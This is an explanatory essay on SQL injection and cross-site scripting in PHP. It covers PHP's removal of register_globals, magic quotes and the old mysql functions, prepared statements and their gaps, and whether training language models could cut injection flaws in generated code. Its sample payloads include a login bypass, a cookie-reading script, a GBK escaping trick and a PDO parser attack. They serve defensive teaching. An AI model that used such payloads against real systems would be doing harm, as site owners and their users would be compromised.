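# Secure Defaults in PHP and in Language Models: Can Training Remove Injection Flaws from Generated Code?

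## SQL injection, cross-site scripting and the two places a fix can sit

SQL injection and cross-site scripting (XSS) are security flaws in web software that let user input run as code. SQL is the language most programs use to communicate with their databases, and in SQL injection the database reads user input as part of a command instead of as data. In XSS, user input reaches a web page as markup or script and runs in another user's browser. PHP, a programming language made for building web pages, has a long history of both flaws. Over two decades, its maintainers and the developers of the web frameworks built on it (ready-made foundations for web applications) changed the defaults programmers got, and the flaws became less common. Language models now write much of the code that people once typed, so training the models to write safe code is another possible fix.

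The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws that the US nonprofit MITRE maintains, lists SQL injection as *CWE-89*, cross-site scripting (XSS) as *CWE-79*, and the basic form of XSS, which relies on script-related HTML tags, as *CWE-80*. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on web security, ranked injection fifth among web application risks in 2025, and the category had more entries in the public register of known vulnerabilities than any other. OWASP describes XSS as frequent but low in impact, and SQL injection as infrequent but high in impact. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, issued a joint alert with the FBI after attackers used SQL injection in a file-transfer product, affecting thousands of organisations. The agencies complained that manufacturers still shipped products with the flaw, although it and its remedies had been publicly documented for two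 decades.

### A login query and a comment

A PHP page that checks a password might build its query with the following code, adapted from an example on the PHP manual's page for *mysql_real_escape_string*.

```php
$sql = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE user='" . $_POST['username']
     . "' AND password='" . $_POST['password'] . "'";
mysqli_query($link, $sql);
```

`$_POST` holds whatever the visitor entered in the form, the dots join the pieces into one string, and the last line sends that string to the database. With an ordinary name and password the query does what the programmer meant. Now suppose the visitor enters `aidan` as the name and `' OR ''='` as the password. The database receives this:

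```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE user='aidan' AND password='' OR ''=''
```

The first quote mark in the input closes the string that the programmer had opened, so the database parses what follows as SQL. Databases evaluate AND before OR, so the condition becomes "the user is aidan and the password is empty, or an empty string equals an empty string". The part after OR is true for every row, so the query returns the whole table, and a script that only checks whether some row came back lets the visitor in.

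An attacker can do worse than get past a login. On database servers that accept several statements at once, the attacker can end the programmer's query with a semicolon and add a second one that deletes a table, as MITRE shows with a similar query. The same line of code also fails for an honest visitor named O'Reilly, because the database reads the apostrophe in the name as a quote mark, which breaks the query.

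The XSS case needs even less code. Here a page prints a comment that an earlier visitor left:

```php
echo '<div class="comment">' . $row['comment'] . '</div>';
```

An attacker posts `<script>alert(document.cookie)</script>` as the comment. The site stores it, and the browser of every later visitor receives this:

```html
<div class="comment"><script>alert(document.cookie)</script></div>
```

The browser runs the commenter's script with the site's privileges because the script arrived from the site. Those privileges include access to the cookie that typically keeps the visitor logged in. This script only displays the cookie in a box. A real attack would send the cookie to the attacker or, in a variant that MITRE describes, show a fake login form on the page and collect passwords. A page that prints back part of the link the visitor just clicked has the same flaw, even if the site never stores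 the script. The attacker then only needs to get people to click a link containing the script.

### One cause, many sinks

Both programs combine the programmer's instructions and a stranger's data in one string. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes this mishandling of data and instructions as a recurring problem in computer security, common to SQL injection, XSS and many other critical flaws.

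The damage happens at the sink, the point in a program where something interprets a string, such as a database call or the writing of a page. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (Kern, 2024), an account of a decade of work at Google, identifies the design of the sinks as the root cause. They typically accept any string, so the programmer has to make sure it is harmless. The sink cannot easily check this because, as *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) points out, a string is only a sequence of characters and carries no record of where each one came from. When the login query reaches the database, the quote marks typed by the programmer look exactly like those typed by the attacker.

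An injection class is all the injection flaws of one kind, counted together across programs. Counting them together makes sense because the individual bugs are so similar. According to MITRE, attackers compromised a large number of web servers in 2008 with a single SQL injection string that worked against many different programs. Fixing one of those programs would not have protected the others.

### Vigilance and secure defaults

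The older remedy relies on each programmer to remember the right precaution at each sink. For the comment example, PHP supplies the function `htmlspecialchars`, which replaces characters that have a meaning in HTML with harmless equivalents, so that a browser displays an angle bracket instead of starting a tag. PHP's beginners' lesson *Dealing with Forms* calls the function in the first line that prints a visitor's name, then remarks that the code should be obvious apart from this call and a number conversion. The remark is fair, but the call is the part that matters for security, and a programmer who leaves it out gets a page that appears to work perfectly.

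Programmers had a stronger incentive to write unsafe code when working with databases. Caudill (2013) compared two ways of inserting a name into a database from PHP. The unsafe way took one readable line, while the safe way took three lines and was harder to follow. The safe way used a parameterised query, whose text is fixed and whose values the program supplies separately. Newcomers also saw unsafe examples first.

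Protecting one sink also does not protect another. One of MITRE's examples of XSS is a PHP site whose programmer correctly neutralised every name against SQL injection before storing it. A second page then printed the stored names without escaping them, so any HTML in them reached visitors.

According to Kern's 2024 article, a large web application can have hundreds of places that pass data to a sink, and one omission can compromise the whole application. In a hypothetical but plausible case, an application has 300 such places and programmers get each one right 99% of the time, independently. The chance that all 300 are right is 0.99^300, or about 5%, and the expected number of flaws is three. Even at 99.9%, a demanding standard, about one application in four would have at least one flaw. Kern concludes that education cannot solve the problem, because even people who understand these flaws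 thoroughly sometimes make mistakes.

A secure default is safe behaviour that a programmer gets without asking for it. The usual example for web pages is auto-escaping, in which a template engine neutralises every inserted value. Most secure defaults come with an escape hatch, a documented way to switch them off, because programs sometimes have good reason to print real markup or run an unusual query. A default can also be badly chosen, as was PHP's magic quotes, an early automatic treatment of all input that PHP later dropped. With a good default, a programmer has to do something extra to create a flaw, and a reviewer can search for it. When programmers have to remember each protection themselves, flaws come from forgetting one, which leaves no mark in the code.

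### How a language model comes to write code

A language model writes code the same way it writes prose. It works on tokens, which are fragments of text often about the size of a short word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token.

The model first learns those probabilities from very large collections of text, including public code, manuals, tutorials and forum answers. At each position, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This step does not distinguish safe code from unsafe code. If many of the tutorials build queries by joining strings, a joined string becomes a likely continuation. Outdated code also stays in these sources. PHP 7.0.0 removed the database extension described in the manual page quoted above, but the page and its examples remain online.

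Post-training follows, in several forms that developers usually combine:

- With worked examples, the model trains on good answers to requests and learns to imitate them.
- With preferences, a person or another program compares two answers to the same request, and training makes the better one more probable.
- With rewards, a program scores each answer, perhaps by running tests on the code or by passing it to a static analyser (a program that looks for flaws in code without running it), and training reinforces whatever scored well.

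Training on examples, comparisons or a score can favour the safe form, provided that someone has built safety into whichever is used. If a score depends only on whether the login works, a query that joins user input into the SQL string gets full marks.

When a user asks for a login page, the model draws one token at a time according to its probabilities, appending each to the text until the program is complete. Suppose that where the query needs the visitor's name, the model gives the safe form a probability of 98% and the joined one 2%. About one run in fifty goes wrong there, and once the model has begun a joined string, it tends to complete it. Developers can have the model always take the most probable token, which removes chance but not the influence of context. In a file already full of joined queries, another joined query may well be the most probable continuation. Coding agents also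 read files, run tests and revise, but they still generate each line by the same process.

Prompt injection is a separate problem from injection flaws in generated code. An attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a job applicant's CV, and the model acts on them. David C warns against treating this as a relative of SQL injection, because a database can keep instructions and data apart, while a language model only predicts the next token. When a model writes PHP that is open to SQL injection, the flaw is in its output, and database libraries and template engines can protect that code as they protect code written by people.

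### Two places for a fix, three meanings of "removed"

A framework-side fix changes the language, library or framework to alter what code does or is allowed to do. A model-side fix changes a language model's training to alter which code the model tends to write. For the login query, a framework-side fix might make the database library reject the joined string, whoever wrote it. After a model-side fix, the model would usually write a different line, but PHP would still run the dangerous line if it appeared in the code.

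A fix in the framework protects code written by people and by models, but only if they use the new version and do not bypass its protections. A fix in the model's training requires no framework upgrade and can apply to every language and framework the model writes for, but it does not protect existing code or code from other authors. The effects of the two fixes are also easy to confuse when measuring results. If a model writes a comment page with an auto-escaping template, the page is safe, but possibly only because of the template.

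Claims that a fix has "eliminated" an injection class can mean different things, the weakest being that the flaws have become rarer. David C gives this kind of account of SQL injection, in which attacks peaked around 2010, a decade of breaches led to better defaults and approaches, and the flaw is now seldom seen in websites. A flaw that has become rare can still appear in some products, as it did in the one that prompted the alert from CISA and the FBI.

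A stronger claim is that the flaws are absent in practice, meaning nobody has found one in a large body of code over a long time. Kern reports that the hundreds of Google applications that use the company's hardened database interfaces have had no reported SQL injection for more than a decade. These are Google's own figures and exclude unreported flaws, but the period is long and attackers have had strong reasons to look for flaws.

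The strongest claim is that the flaws are impossible unless someone opts out. Google's interfaces also aim for this. Their query function accepts only a special type of string, which programmers can build from text in the program's own source code but not from user input, so the login query above would not compile. A team that needs an exception has to get onto a list that security experts control. Kern concedes that a determined programmer could still rebuild an attacker's string one character at a time from a table of permitted characters. The design assumes good intentions and rules out only accidental flaws, but in Kern's experience trusted developers are very unlikely to write anything so plainly wrong.

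Counting flaws can show whether they are rare or absent in a sample, but impossibility is a property of the tools and can be established only by examining the rule. If a model writes 1,000 programs and none has a flaw, the usual 95% bound still allows a true rate of about 3 in 1,000, and it holds only for requests like the ones in the test. Which of the three (rarity, absence or impossibility) did PHP and its frameworks achieve for SQL injection and for XSS, and which could training a model achieve?

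## What PHP removed, and what it declined to add

PHP's maintainers have fought injection mostly by removing features. Between 2002 and 2015 they removed two that handled visitors' input badly, along with a database extension that could not pass a value separately from the query. Other developers wanted to build protection into the language, but PHP has so far adopted none of their main proposals. Such proposals are written up as a request for comments (RFC), which PHP's developers discuss on a mailing list and may then vote on.

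### register_globals

In early PHP, a form field called `city` became a variable called `$city` before the script's first line ran. The setting responsible, register_globals, did the same with cookies and with anything a visitor added to the link. PHP also lets programmers use a variable without first giving it a value, so a visitor could supply one instead. The release announcement for PHP 4.1.0 gives this example:

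```php
if (authenticate_user()) {
  $authenticated = true;
}
```

If the login fails, the script never sets `$authenticated`. But a visitor who adds `?authenticated=1` to the URL has already set it, and will pass any later check of that variable.

This could lead to SQL injection or XSS, though it is neither. Suppose a script sets `$where` only when the visitor picks a category, then adds it to a query. A visitor who picks no category but sends a field called `where` can write that part of the SQL.

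PHP 4.1.0, released in December 2001, left register_globals on but introduced arrays such as `$_GET` and `$_POST`, which let programmers specify where they expected a value to come from. The announcement conceded that PHP "makes it too easy to write insecure code", which is the case for secure defaults. In April 2002, PHP 4.2.0 turned register_globals off by default. Many programmers had never heard of the setting and, according to the PHP Manual, assumed that PHP simply worked that way. When a user reported breakage that May, PHP's founder, Rasmus Lerdorf, apologised on PHP's bug tracker (2002) for the inconvenience but called the change necessary.

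In 2001 the maintainers said they had no plans to remove the setting in the foreseeable future, because most of the world's PHP code relied on it. They later deprecated it (marked it for removal) in PHP 5.3 and deleted it in 5.4. A programmer can still recreate the old behaviour, but only by deliberately calling `extract($_GET)`.

### Magic quotes, a default in the wrong place

Magic quotes automatically put a backslash in front of every quote mark and backslash in the data a visitor sent. This stopped the login attack described earlier. The password `' OR ''='` reached the query as `\' OR \'\'=\'`, and MySQL, the database most PHP sites used, treated the whole string as a password. The PHP manual, which the security author Shiflett quotes in *Magic Quotes*, said the feature was there to help keep beginners' code from being dangerous.

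PHP added the backslashes as the data arrived, before the program had decided what to do with it. The consultancy thePHP.cc, in *Why Magic Quotes are gone in PHP 7*, calls this the main conceptual problem, since correct escaping depends on the destination. A backslash protects a quoted string in MySQL, but it gives no protection in a web page and is a stray character in an e-mail. A program may well send the same value to all three, and no single treatment of the input can suit them all.

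With magic quotes on, if a visitor named O'Reilly fills in a contact form, the e-mail arrives signed O\\'Reilly, a nuisance the PHP Manual mentions. If the page also prints the name back into the form, PHP escapes both the quote mark and the existing backslash on the next submission. Each round doubles the backslashes and adds one, so the name has one, then three, seven and fifteen. A user had complained about this on PHP's bug tracker by February 2000 and in effect asked for parameterised queries instead. A developer replied that people who disliked magic quotes should not use them.

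The feature also missed attacks. Here is a query that looks up an order by number:

```php
$sql = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id=" . $_GET['id'];
```

A visitor who sends `0 OR 1=1` gets every order in the table. The input contains no quote marks, so magic quotes don't change it. They don't change the malicious comment from the earlier XSS example either. Even when the query puts the input inside quotes, the protection depends on the database. thePHP.cc points out that standard SQL escapes a quote mark with a second quote mark. Where a database follows that rule strictly, the backslash is an ordinary character and the attacker's quote mark still closes the string.

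Administrators could also turn the feature on or off for each server, which made it worse. A program that relied on it had no protection on a server where it was off, and a program that did its own escaping ended up with doubled backslashes where it was on. Careful programmers had the extra work of checking the setting, stripping out PHP's backslashes and escaping the data again at the point of use.

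Removing magic quotes was awkward because they did stop some attacks. Olson (2008), in *Request for Comments*, planned to deprecate them in PHP 5.3 and remove them in PHP 6, which was never released. Convissor (2011), in another *Request for Comments*, found them still on by default in PHP itself, although the configuration files that came with PHP turned them off. PHP 5.3 showed its deprecation warning only to administrators who had explicitly switched the feature on, so administrators of sites using the built-in default got no warning. Convissor warned that some of those sites were unknowingly relying on magic quotes to escape their SQL.

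Convissor proposed several releases with more prominent warnings. In July 2011, PHP's *Voting for 5.4 features* recorded a 50 to 4 vote for removing magic quotes in the next release, and Convissor withdrew the plan. A script that only magic quotes had protected became injectable when its server moved to 5.4. Anthony Ferrara, a PHP developer, later argued that by the time of 5.3 no current open-source tool depended on the feature. His argument does not cover the private scripts that Convissor was worried about.

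### The old database functions

The original MySQL functions, whose names all began with `mysql_`, had a different defect. `mysql_query` accepted a finished SQL string and, optionally, a connection, so a programmer could escape a value before joining it to the string but could not send it separately. The extension dated from MySQL 3.23, when the database server did not yet have prepared statements, the usual way to run a parameterised query. The maintainers added little afterwards. Two newer extensions, mysqli and PDO, did support prepared statements.

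PHP's *Request for Comments* on deprecating the extension drew much more resistance than the end of magic quotes. WordPress and the hosting control panel Plesk still required the old functions, thousands of tutorials taught them, and nobody was sure that web hosts offered the replacements. Ferrara supported deprecation but wanted to hold back the warnings for another release to give large projects time to move. Ángel González objected that the extension was not broken, since good developers had used it safely for a long time. They had, but safety still depended on each programmer taking care with every query.

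The proposal passed by 25 votes to 12 in December 2012, and from PHP 5.5 every connection through the old functions produced a deprecation notice. In January 2015 the developers voted 28 to 12 to drop the extension from PHP 7, according to PHP RFC Watch's *Remove deprecated functionality in PHP 7*. In the same ballot, they voted 36 to 0 to remove two leftover magic-quotes functions.

Removing the old functions gave only limited protection against SQL injection. The vulnerable login query in the previous section calls `mysqli_query`, one of the replacements, and PHP still runs it. A developer could convert an old program by changing the function names and swapping the arguments, leaving every joined string in place. PHP 7 does stop with an error when code calls `mysql_query`, whether a developer copied the call from an old tutorial or a language model learned it from one. However, it gives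 no error when a model writes `mysqli_query` with a joined string.

### Making PHP track where strings come from

PHP could stop the joined string itself only if it tracked which parts of a query came from a visitor. Wietse Venema, an IBM researcher who had written the mail server Postfix, proposed a way to do this in *Run-time taint support proposal* (2006). PHP would mark outside data as "tainted" and raise an alert when that data reached a sink. The option would be off by default, and Venema described it as primarily an education tool.

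PHP's taint draft (2008) describes a working version of taint tracking. Data from the web or a database carries several labels, one for each kind of sink where it could do harm, and the labels remain when the program joins strings. `htmlspecialchars` removes the HTML label but leaves the MySQL one, so a programmer who has escaped for the wrong destination still gets a warning. Ordinary test input is enough to trigger it. Venema measured a slowdown of only 0.5 to 1.5% on PHP's own test suite.

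A programmer could follow the warning's advice and still leave the injection flaw in place. For the order query above, PHP would advise calling the MySQL escaping function. That call would remove the label, but `0 OR 1=1` would still return every order, because the value has no quote marks around it and contains nothing to escape. The label tracks whether the program called a function, which doesn't establish that the result is safe where it is used. An `untaint()` function also cleared the labels from any value, and critics expected programmers to use it just to silence the warnings.

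Venema's draft went inactive without being adopted. Xinchen Hui, another PHP developer, turned the idea into an optional extension that is still maintained. Packagist's *laruence/taint* (2026) lists version 3.0.0, dated August 2026. Its instructions tell users to keep the extension off production servers because it slows applications down.

Matt Tait's 2015 proposal for PHP, *Automatic SQL Injection Protection*, reversed the test by marking strings known to be safe, starting with text in the program's own source code. Joining two marked strings would preserve the mark, but adding a visitor's text would remove it, and no escaping function could restore it. Each database function would check its query for the mark. It would reject the order query even if the visitor sent a harmless 7, but accept it if the programmer had first converted the input to an integer. A visitor's choice could still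 determine which of two fixed strings went into a query.

Administrators could choose to block unmarked queries, log a warning, or keep the old behaviour in a mode Tait named "legacy vulnerable". Programs whose users type their own SQL, such as the database manager phpMyAdmin, could pass an opt-out flag with an alarming name that auditors could easily find.

Developers objected that Tait's plan added a lot of complexity to prevent one kind of injection, and that it affected every SQL function in PHP. Ferrara was among the critics, and Tait answered that queries could still include table names from configuration variables if those values were also marked safe. Craig Francis (2015) supported Tait on the mailing list, admitting that he had made such mistakes himself and adding that they were very easy to make with libraries that build queries from objects. Tait's plan would have affected existing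 sites more than Venema's, because administrators would have had to select the vulnerable mode to keep PHP's existing behavior. The plan apparently never came to a vote, and PHP 7 shipped without it.

Francis came back in 2021 with a smaller version. PHP's *Is_Literal* RFC kept the mark on source-code strings but left PHP's own database functions alone. It added only a function that reports whether a string carries the mark:

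```php
is_literal('SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id=?');              // true
is_literal('SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id=' . $_GET['id']); // false
```

A database library could call this on every query it received and decide for itself whether to warn, log or refuse. No existing program would break. The RFC answers a long list of objections:

- Table and column names cannot be parameters. The program can pick them from a list in its source code, Francis replied, so that the visitor chooses an entry but never supplies the text.
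- Some systems read table names from configuration files. The library should take those separately and check them.
- Static analysers already look for such flaws. Most programmers never run one, and Psalm, a PHP analyser, missed an escaped but unquoted value even at its strictest level with taint analysis switched on.
- The mark costs time. Preliminary tests found a 0.47% slowdown on a demonstration application that did not connect to a database.
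- A programmer might add a visitor's value 300 lines before the query runs, and the error would appear only at the query. Programmers who want an earlier alarm can write a joining function that checks each piece.
- Nobody can declare a string safe by hand. Francis left this out on purpose, expecting inexperienced developers to apply it to every escaped value.

Opponents saw the last point as a drawback because they expected libraries to insist on marked strings and give experienced programmers no way round the rule for a query they had checked themselves. The proposal needed two-thirds of the vote, according to PHP.Watch's *PHP 8.1 RFC*, and lost 10 to 23. Francis complained that only four of the 23 opponents had explained their votes on the mailing list, so the reasons for the defeat are only partly public. Psalm and PHPStan, another analyser, added a version of the check anyway.

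PHP 8.1, the release Francis had aimed for, did improve one existing default. Its HTML escaping functions now convert single quotes by default. This removed what PentesterLab's *Is PHP REALLY Getting Better?* (2024) describes as a quick way to find bugs in PHP applications.

A successor, PHP's *LiteralString* RFC, would turn the mark into a proper type, as Python has done. Despite its similar name, *PHP RFC: Literal Scalar Types* (Gmati, 2026) proposes types that limit a value to a fixed set, such as "ASC" or "DESC" for a sort order. These would make a useful allow-list but would not record where a string came from.

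*PHP RFC: New function mysqli_quote_string* (Tekiela, 2025), the closest thing to a new SQL injection fix, is narrower still. It proposes a method that escapes a value and puts quote marks around it in one step. In the order query, the visitor's `0 OR 1=1` would then arrive as a single quoted value. Tekiela calls the missing quotes the "last remaining SQL injection loophole", but that is true only for programmers who already escape their values, and the method would not protect a query that joins in unescaped ones.

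### A tag that escapes

PHP templates print a value with the tag `<?= $comment ?>`, which doesn't escape it. *Escaping RFC for PHP Core* (Brady and Ohgaki, 2012) proposed built-in tools for escaping untrusted values, but the proposal went inactive. PHP's escaping-operator RFC of 2016 aimed instead to make escaping more convenient. It proposed a new tag, `<?* $comment ?>`, that would pass the value through an escaping function chosen by the application.

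Many projects already had a short function for this, usually called `h`. According to the RFC, nothing reminds a programmer to write `<?= h($comment) ?>` instead of `<?= $comment ?>`. With two tags, the programmer has to choose one, and the safe one is just as short. In a poll on a Russian technology site, 56% of 508 respondents said such a tag would be useful, but PHP's developers voted it down 28 to 0.

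One of their objections is hard to answer. Somebody who forgets `h` can just as easily type `<?=` out of habit, and then the new tag protects nothing. The tag made escaping more convenient, but programmers still had to remember to use it, whereas a secure default would have changed `<?=` itself. The RFC suggested that `<?=` should perhaps have escaped output from the start, with a longer form for raw output, but making that change in 2016 would have altered the output of existing templates.

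Sergei Issaev revived the idea in December 2025 with the tag `<?~`, later `<?:`, and met much the same resistance. Escaping for HTML text is wrong in other parts of a page. For instance, if a visitor supplies `javascript:alert(1)` as the target of a link, `htmlspecialchars` leaves it unchanged, and clicking the link runs the script. Several developers feared that an official escaping tag would lead programmers to stop thinking about such cases. Another argued that the tag's rules would have to change over time, and that a server-wide setting to control them would repeat the problems of magic quotes.

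That comparison is only partly fair. Issaev's tag escapes a value at the point where it is written into a page, although without regard to which part of the page, whereas magic quotes escaped values without regard to their destination at all. But the warning about settings was sound, and Issaev's final version included a setting. By then Issaev had conceded that the syntax mainly added convenience and did not in itself improve security.

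A more ambitious proposal, *PHP RFC: Native Markup Expressions* (Hammett, 2026), followed in July 2026. It would let programmers write HTML directly as a PHP value, and PHP would escape anything inserted into it by default. Code in the new style would have a true secure default, but `<?=` would still print raw text. The RFC was published as under discussion, targeting PHP 8.7 or 9.0.

### How long the removals took

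The dates below are those of PHP's releases, except for the manual warning. The last column counts from formal deprecation to removal.

| Feature | First step against it | Deprecated | Removed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| register_globals | Off by default in 4.2, April 2002 | 5.3, June 2009 | 5.4, March 2012 | 2 years 8 months |
| Magic quotes | Deprecated in 5.3 | 5.3, June 2009 | 5.4, March 2012 | 2 years 8 months |
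| `mysql_*` functions | Warnings in the manual, June 2012 | 5.5, June 2013 | 7.0, December 2015 | 2 years 5 months |

When PHP 5.3 deprecated register_globals, the setting had already been off by default for seven years, so PHP phased it out more slowly than the short interval between deprecation and removal suggests. For sites that ran magic quotes on the built-in default, that interval was effectively zero because PHP never showed them the deprecation warning.

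Removals also did not reach every site on their release dates. Even the 2002 change applied mainly to new installations, because a server whose configuration file already switched register_globals on kept it on. A web host's guide, *Enabling and disabling the PHP register_globals directive*, explains how customers on PHP 5.3 or earlier could switch it back on. In 2014, two years after PHP 5.4 came out, a contributor to WordPress Trac's *The Road to Magic Quotes Sanity* explained that many sites were still on older versions because they generally stayed on whatever their host had offered when the owner signed up. Few owners ever changed the version, and hosts did not change it for them for fear of breaking something.

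Those sites kept working with the old behaviour, but PHP's maintainers stopped issuing security fixes for 5.3 in August 2014. Opponents of the `mysql_*` deprecation had warned that each removal makes old programs harder to upgrade, so a change meant to make PHP safer can keep some sites on the unsafe version. Applications eventually forced upgrades by requiring newer versions of PHP. By December 2025, WordPress' *Coding Standard Proposal* (2025) could take PHP 7.4 as the minimum, a version that has no register_globals, magic quotes or built-in `mysql_*` functions.

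## Queries with parameters and what they leave open

mysqli and PDO, the extensions that replaced the old `mysql_*` functions, can send a query and its values to the database separately. This fully prevents injection through the values but not through other parts of the query, and PHP never required programmers to do it.

### How a prepared statement works

Here is the login query from the first section, rewritten with PDO:

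```php
$stmt = $pdo->prepare('SELECT * FROM users WHERE user = ? AND password = ?');
$stmt->execute([$_POST['username'], $_POST['password']]);
$user = $stmt->fetch();
```

It runs in three steps:

1. `prepare` sends the query text to the database, question marks included. The database parses it as a search of one table with two conditions, each comparing a column with a value still to come, and plans how to run the search.
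2. `execute` sends the two values. They arrive as data for that statement, so the database does not parse them as SQL.
3. The database runs the plan it already has, using the values where the question marks were.

If the attacker enters `' OR ''='` as the password, the database looks for a user whose password is those nine characters and finds none. The quote marks cannot close a string because the database parsed the query before it received them. For the same reason, a user whose name contains an apostrophe, such as O'Reilly, can log in normally.

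The PHP Manual's *Prepared statements and stored procedures* lists speed first among the benefits of prepared statements, which let the database parse a query once and run it many times. According to the same page, an application that uses only prepared statements will have no SQL injection, unless it builds other parts of the query from unescaped input.

### The same line for every value

Whether escaping works depends on the surrounding code, as the order query in the previous section showed. A programmer also has to know whether an earlier function already escaped the value and whether a visitor supplied it.

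With a placeholder, the programmer never has to trace where the data came from, because the same `?` works for a form field, a value from another table or a constant.

Tracing is easy to get wrong. Suppose a visitor registers under the name `aidan'#`, and the site stores it safely with a parameter. Later the visitor changes their password. The script reads the name back from the site's own table, so the programmer trusts it and joins it into the query:

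```sql
UPDATE users SET password='new' WHERE user='aidan'#'
```

MySQL treats everything after `#` as a comment, so the query changes aidan's password instead. A programmer who binds every value avoids this without having to notice the danger. The line that binds a value also looks the same in every program, so a language model can write it without seeing the rest of the code.

### When PDO builds the string itself

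By default, PDO does not follow those three steps on MySQL. It emulates them. `prepare` sends nothing to the database, so, as the PHP Manual points out, it cannot check the statement. When the program calls `execute`, PDO escapes each value, puts quote marks around it, writes it into the query and sends the finished string. Emulation lets the same PHP code run on databases that have no prepared statements of their own. For the login attack, MySQL receives this:

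```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE user = 'aidan' AND password = '\' OR \'\'=\''
```

The query is still safe, but MySQL now parses the attacker's text, so the protection depends on PDO and MySQL applying the same rules for where each string ends.

PDO could escape text using one character set while MySQL read it using another. In GBK, an encoding for Chinese, some characters take two bytes, and the second can be the same byte as a backslash. Before PHP 5.3.6, released in 2011, PDO ignored the character set named in the connection settings. Programmers therefore switched to GBK with an SQL command, which changed how MySQL read the text but not how PDO escaped it. An attacker could send the first byte of such a character, followed by a quote mark. PDO put a backslash before the quote mark, MySQL read the first byte and the backslash as one Chinese character, and the quote mark closed the string.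 Naming the character set in the connection settings now prevents this. UTF-8 was never affected, because none of its multi-byte characters contains the backslash byte.

A second kind of disagreement is over which question marks are placeholders. PDO finds placeholders with its own small SQL parser, which has to skip question marks inside strings and comments. *A Novel Technique for SQL Injection in PDO's Prepared Statements* (hashkitten, 2025) showed that an attacker can exploit the parser's mistakes when a program joins one escaped piece of input into the query and binds another. The attacker puts a question mark in the escaped piece, where MySQL would read it as part of a column name. PDO mistakes it for a placeholder and writes the bound value there, and part of that value then runs as SQL.

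PHP 8.4 made such attacks harder by giving each database its own parser, where earlier versions had used one parser, modelled on MySQL, for all of them. In those earlier versions, a query on PostgreSQL with emulation switched on could be injectable even if the programmer had escaped the joined value with PDO's quoting function. The PHP Manual understates the risk of the old parser's errors, describing only statements that fail to run.

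The attack on the parser requires joined input, so it cannot affect a query whose text is fixed. Turning emulation off prevents both problems and takes one line:

```php
$pdo->setAttribute(PDO::ATTR_EMULATE_PREPARES, false);
```

The security consultancy Paragon Initiative Enterprises included this line in its recommended PHP 7 code in 2016, but a programmer still has to know to add it.

### What a placeholder cannot stand for

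A placeholder stands for one whole value. Even `LIKE '%?%'` does not work, and the programmer has to attach the percent signs to the value before binding it. Other parts of a query cannot be placeholders at all, because the database needs them to parse the query and plan the search. If the variables below come from a visitor, every line is injectable:

```php
// Table name
$pdo->prepare("SELECT * FROM $table WHERE id = ?");
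// Sort order
$pdo->prepare("SELECT * FROM orders ORDER BY $column $direction");
// List of varying length
$pdo->prepare('SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id IN (' . implode(',', $ids) . ')');
// Raw fragment in a query builder
Order::whereRaw("total > $minimum")->get();
```

Calling `prepare` does not help here, because the visitor's text is already in the query when the database parses it. *Large-Scale Analysis of GitHub and CVEs to Determine Prevalence of SQL Concatenations* (Dennis, Dehaan and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a program concatenates a visitor's sort order into an SQL string and then prepares that string.

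**Table and column names.** *Measuring the Absolute and Relative Prevalence of SQL Concatenations and SQL-Identifier Injections*, by Momeni, Laverghetta and colleagues, extends that study. They surveyed ten database libraries, including PDO and mysqli, across four programming languages and found none that could bind a table or column name as a parameter. One PHP application they tested had a page that listed either customers or staff, and it took the table name, `users` or `crew`, directly from the request. The automatic attack tool sqlmap missed the flaw. WordPress has a placeholder for names, `%i`, but its `prepare` function escapes the input and returns a string instead of creating a true prepared statement.

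**Sort order.** If a programmer writes `ORDER BY ?` and binds a column name, MySQL reports no error. It sorts every row by the same piece of text, which leaves the rows in no particular order. The parameter seems not to work, and joining the string is the obvious next thing to try. The safe way is the one Francis described, a list in the program's own source code:

```php
$column = match ($_GET['sort'] ?? '') {
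    'price' => 'total',
    default => 'created_at',
};
```

**Lists of varying length.** `IN (?)` accepts one value, so a search for three orders needs three question marks. A program can generate them safely by counting the values:

```php
$marks = implode(',', array_fill(0, count($ids), '?'));
```

Libraries that generate placeholders can also have injection flaws. In May 2026, the developers of Drupal, a content management system written in PHP, fixed an SQL injection in its query layer. Searchlight Cyber's *Keys to the Kingdom* (2026) explains that Drupal on PostgreSQL built each placeholder's name from the array key of its value. Visitors who sent the array as JSON could choose the keys, so they could insert SQL through the placeholder names even though Drupal bound the values correctly. On MySQL, Drupal numbered the placeholders itself, so those sites were not vulnerable to this attack.

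Two months later, WordPress fixed an SQL injection in its core, in a parameter that lists authors to exclude from a search. Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) attributes it to insufficient escaping and preparation of the query. In the 6.9 and 7.0 series, attackers could reach it through a second flaw, which let a request skip WordPress's usual input checks. The query relied on those checks, but binding each value in the list would have made it safe without them. Wordfence's firewall blocked more than 11 million attempts, although the company saw no surge in compromised sites, partly because WordPress forced the update wherever it could.

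### Mappers and their raw methods

An object-relational mapper lets a program treat database rows as objects and writes most of the SQL itself. Eloquent comes with the PHP framework Laravel, and Doctrine is common in applications built on another framework, Symfony. Here is a search for a user by name in each:

```php
$user = User::where('user', $_POST['username'])->first();      // Eloquent
$user = $users->findOneBy(['user' => $_POST['username']]);     // Doctrine
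```

Both mappers turn the name into a parameter. The programmer does not write a placeholder and may not know there is one. In Caudill's comparison the unsafe query was shorter, but with a mapper the safe query is the shortest, so a programmer in a hurry has no reason to join strings.

Mappers also handle some parts of a query that placeholders cannot. Doctrine's `findBy` accepts a sort column only if it matches a field the application has declared. Eloquent quotes the column name and rejects any direction other than ascending or descending. According to hashkitten, many mappers built on PDO quote names this way, a pattern the parser attack exploits when emulation is on. Laravel turns emulation off by default.

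The flaw returns through the escape hatches. Eloquent's `whereRaw`, `selectRaw` and `orderByRaw` insert a string into the query unchanged, because some queries need SQL that the mapper cannot express. The vulnerable `whereRaw` call above has a safe version that is barely longer:

```php
Order::whereRaw('total > ?', [$minimum])->get();
```

Reviewers can search for the word "Raw", but injectable conditions are harder to spot in Doctrine. The ordinary `where` method of its query builder takes a condition as text, so `->where("u.user = '$name'")` is injectable, although the method's name gives no sign of this. Doctrine parses the text in its own query language before producing SQL. This limits the attacker to what that language can express, which includes a condition that is true for every user.

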